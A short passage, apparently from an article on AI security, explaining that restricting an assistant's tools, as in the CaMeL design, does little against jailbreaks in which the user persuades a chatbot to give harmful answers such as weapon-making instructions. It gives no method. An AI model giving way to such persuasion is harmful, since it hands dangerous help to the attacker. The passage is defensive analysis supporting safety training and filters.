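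Restricting tools also does little against jailbreaks where the answer itself is harmful. If a user persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, the user is the attacker, and CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. Defenders still need safety training and filters for these attacks, and a way to describe which ones they have tested.
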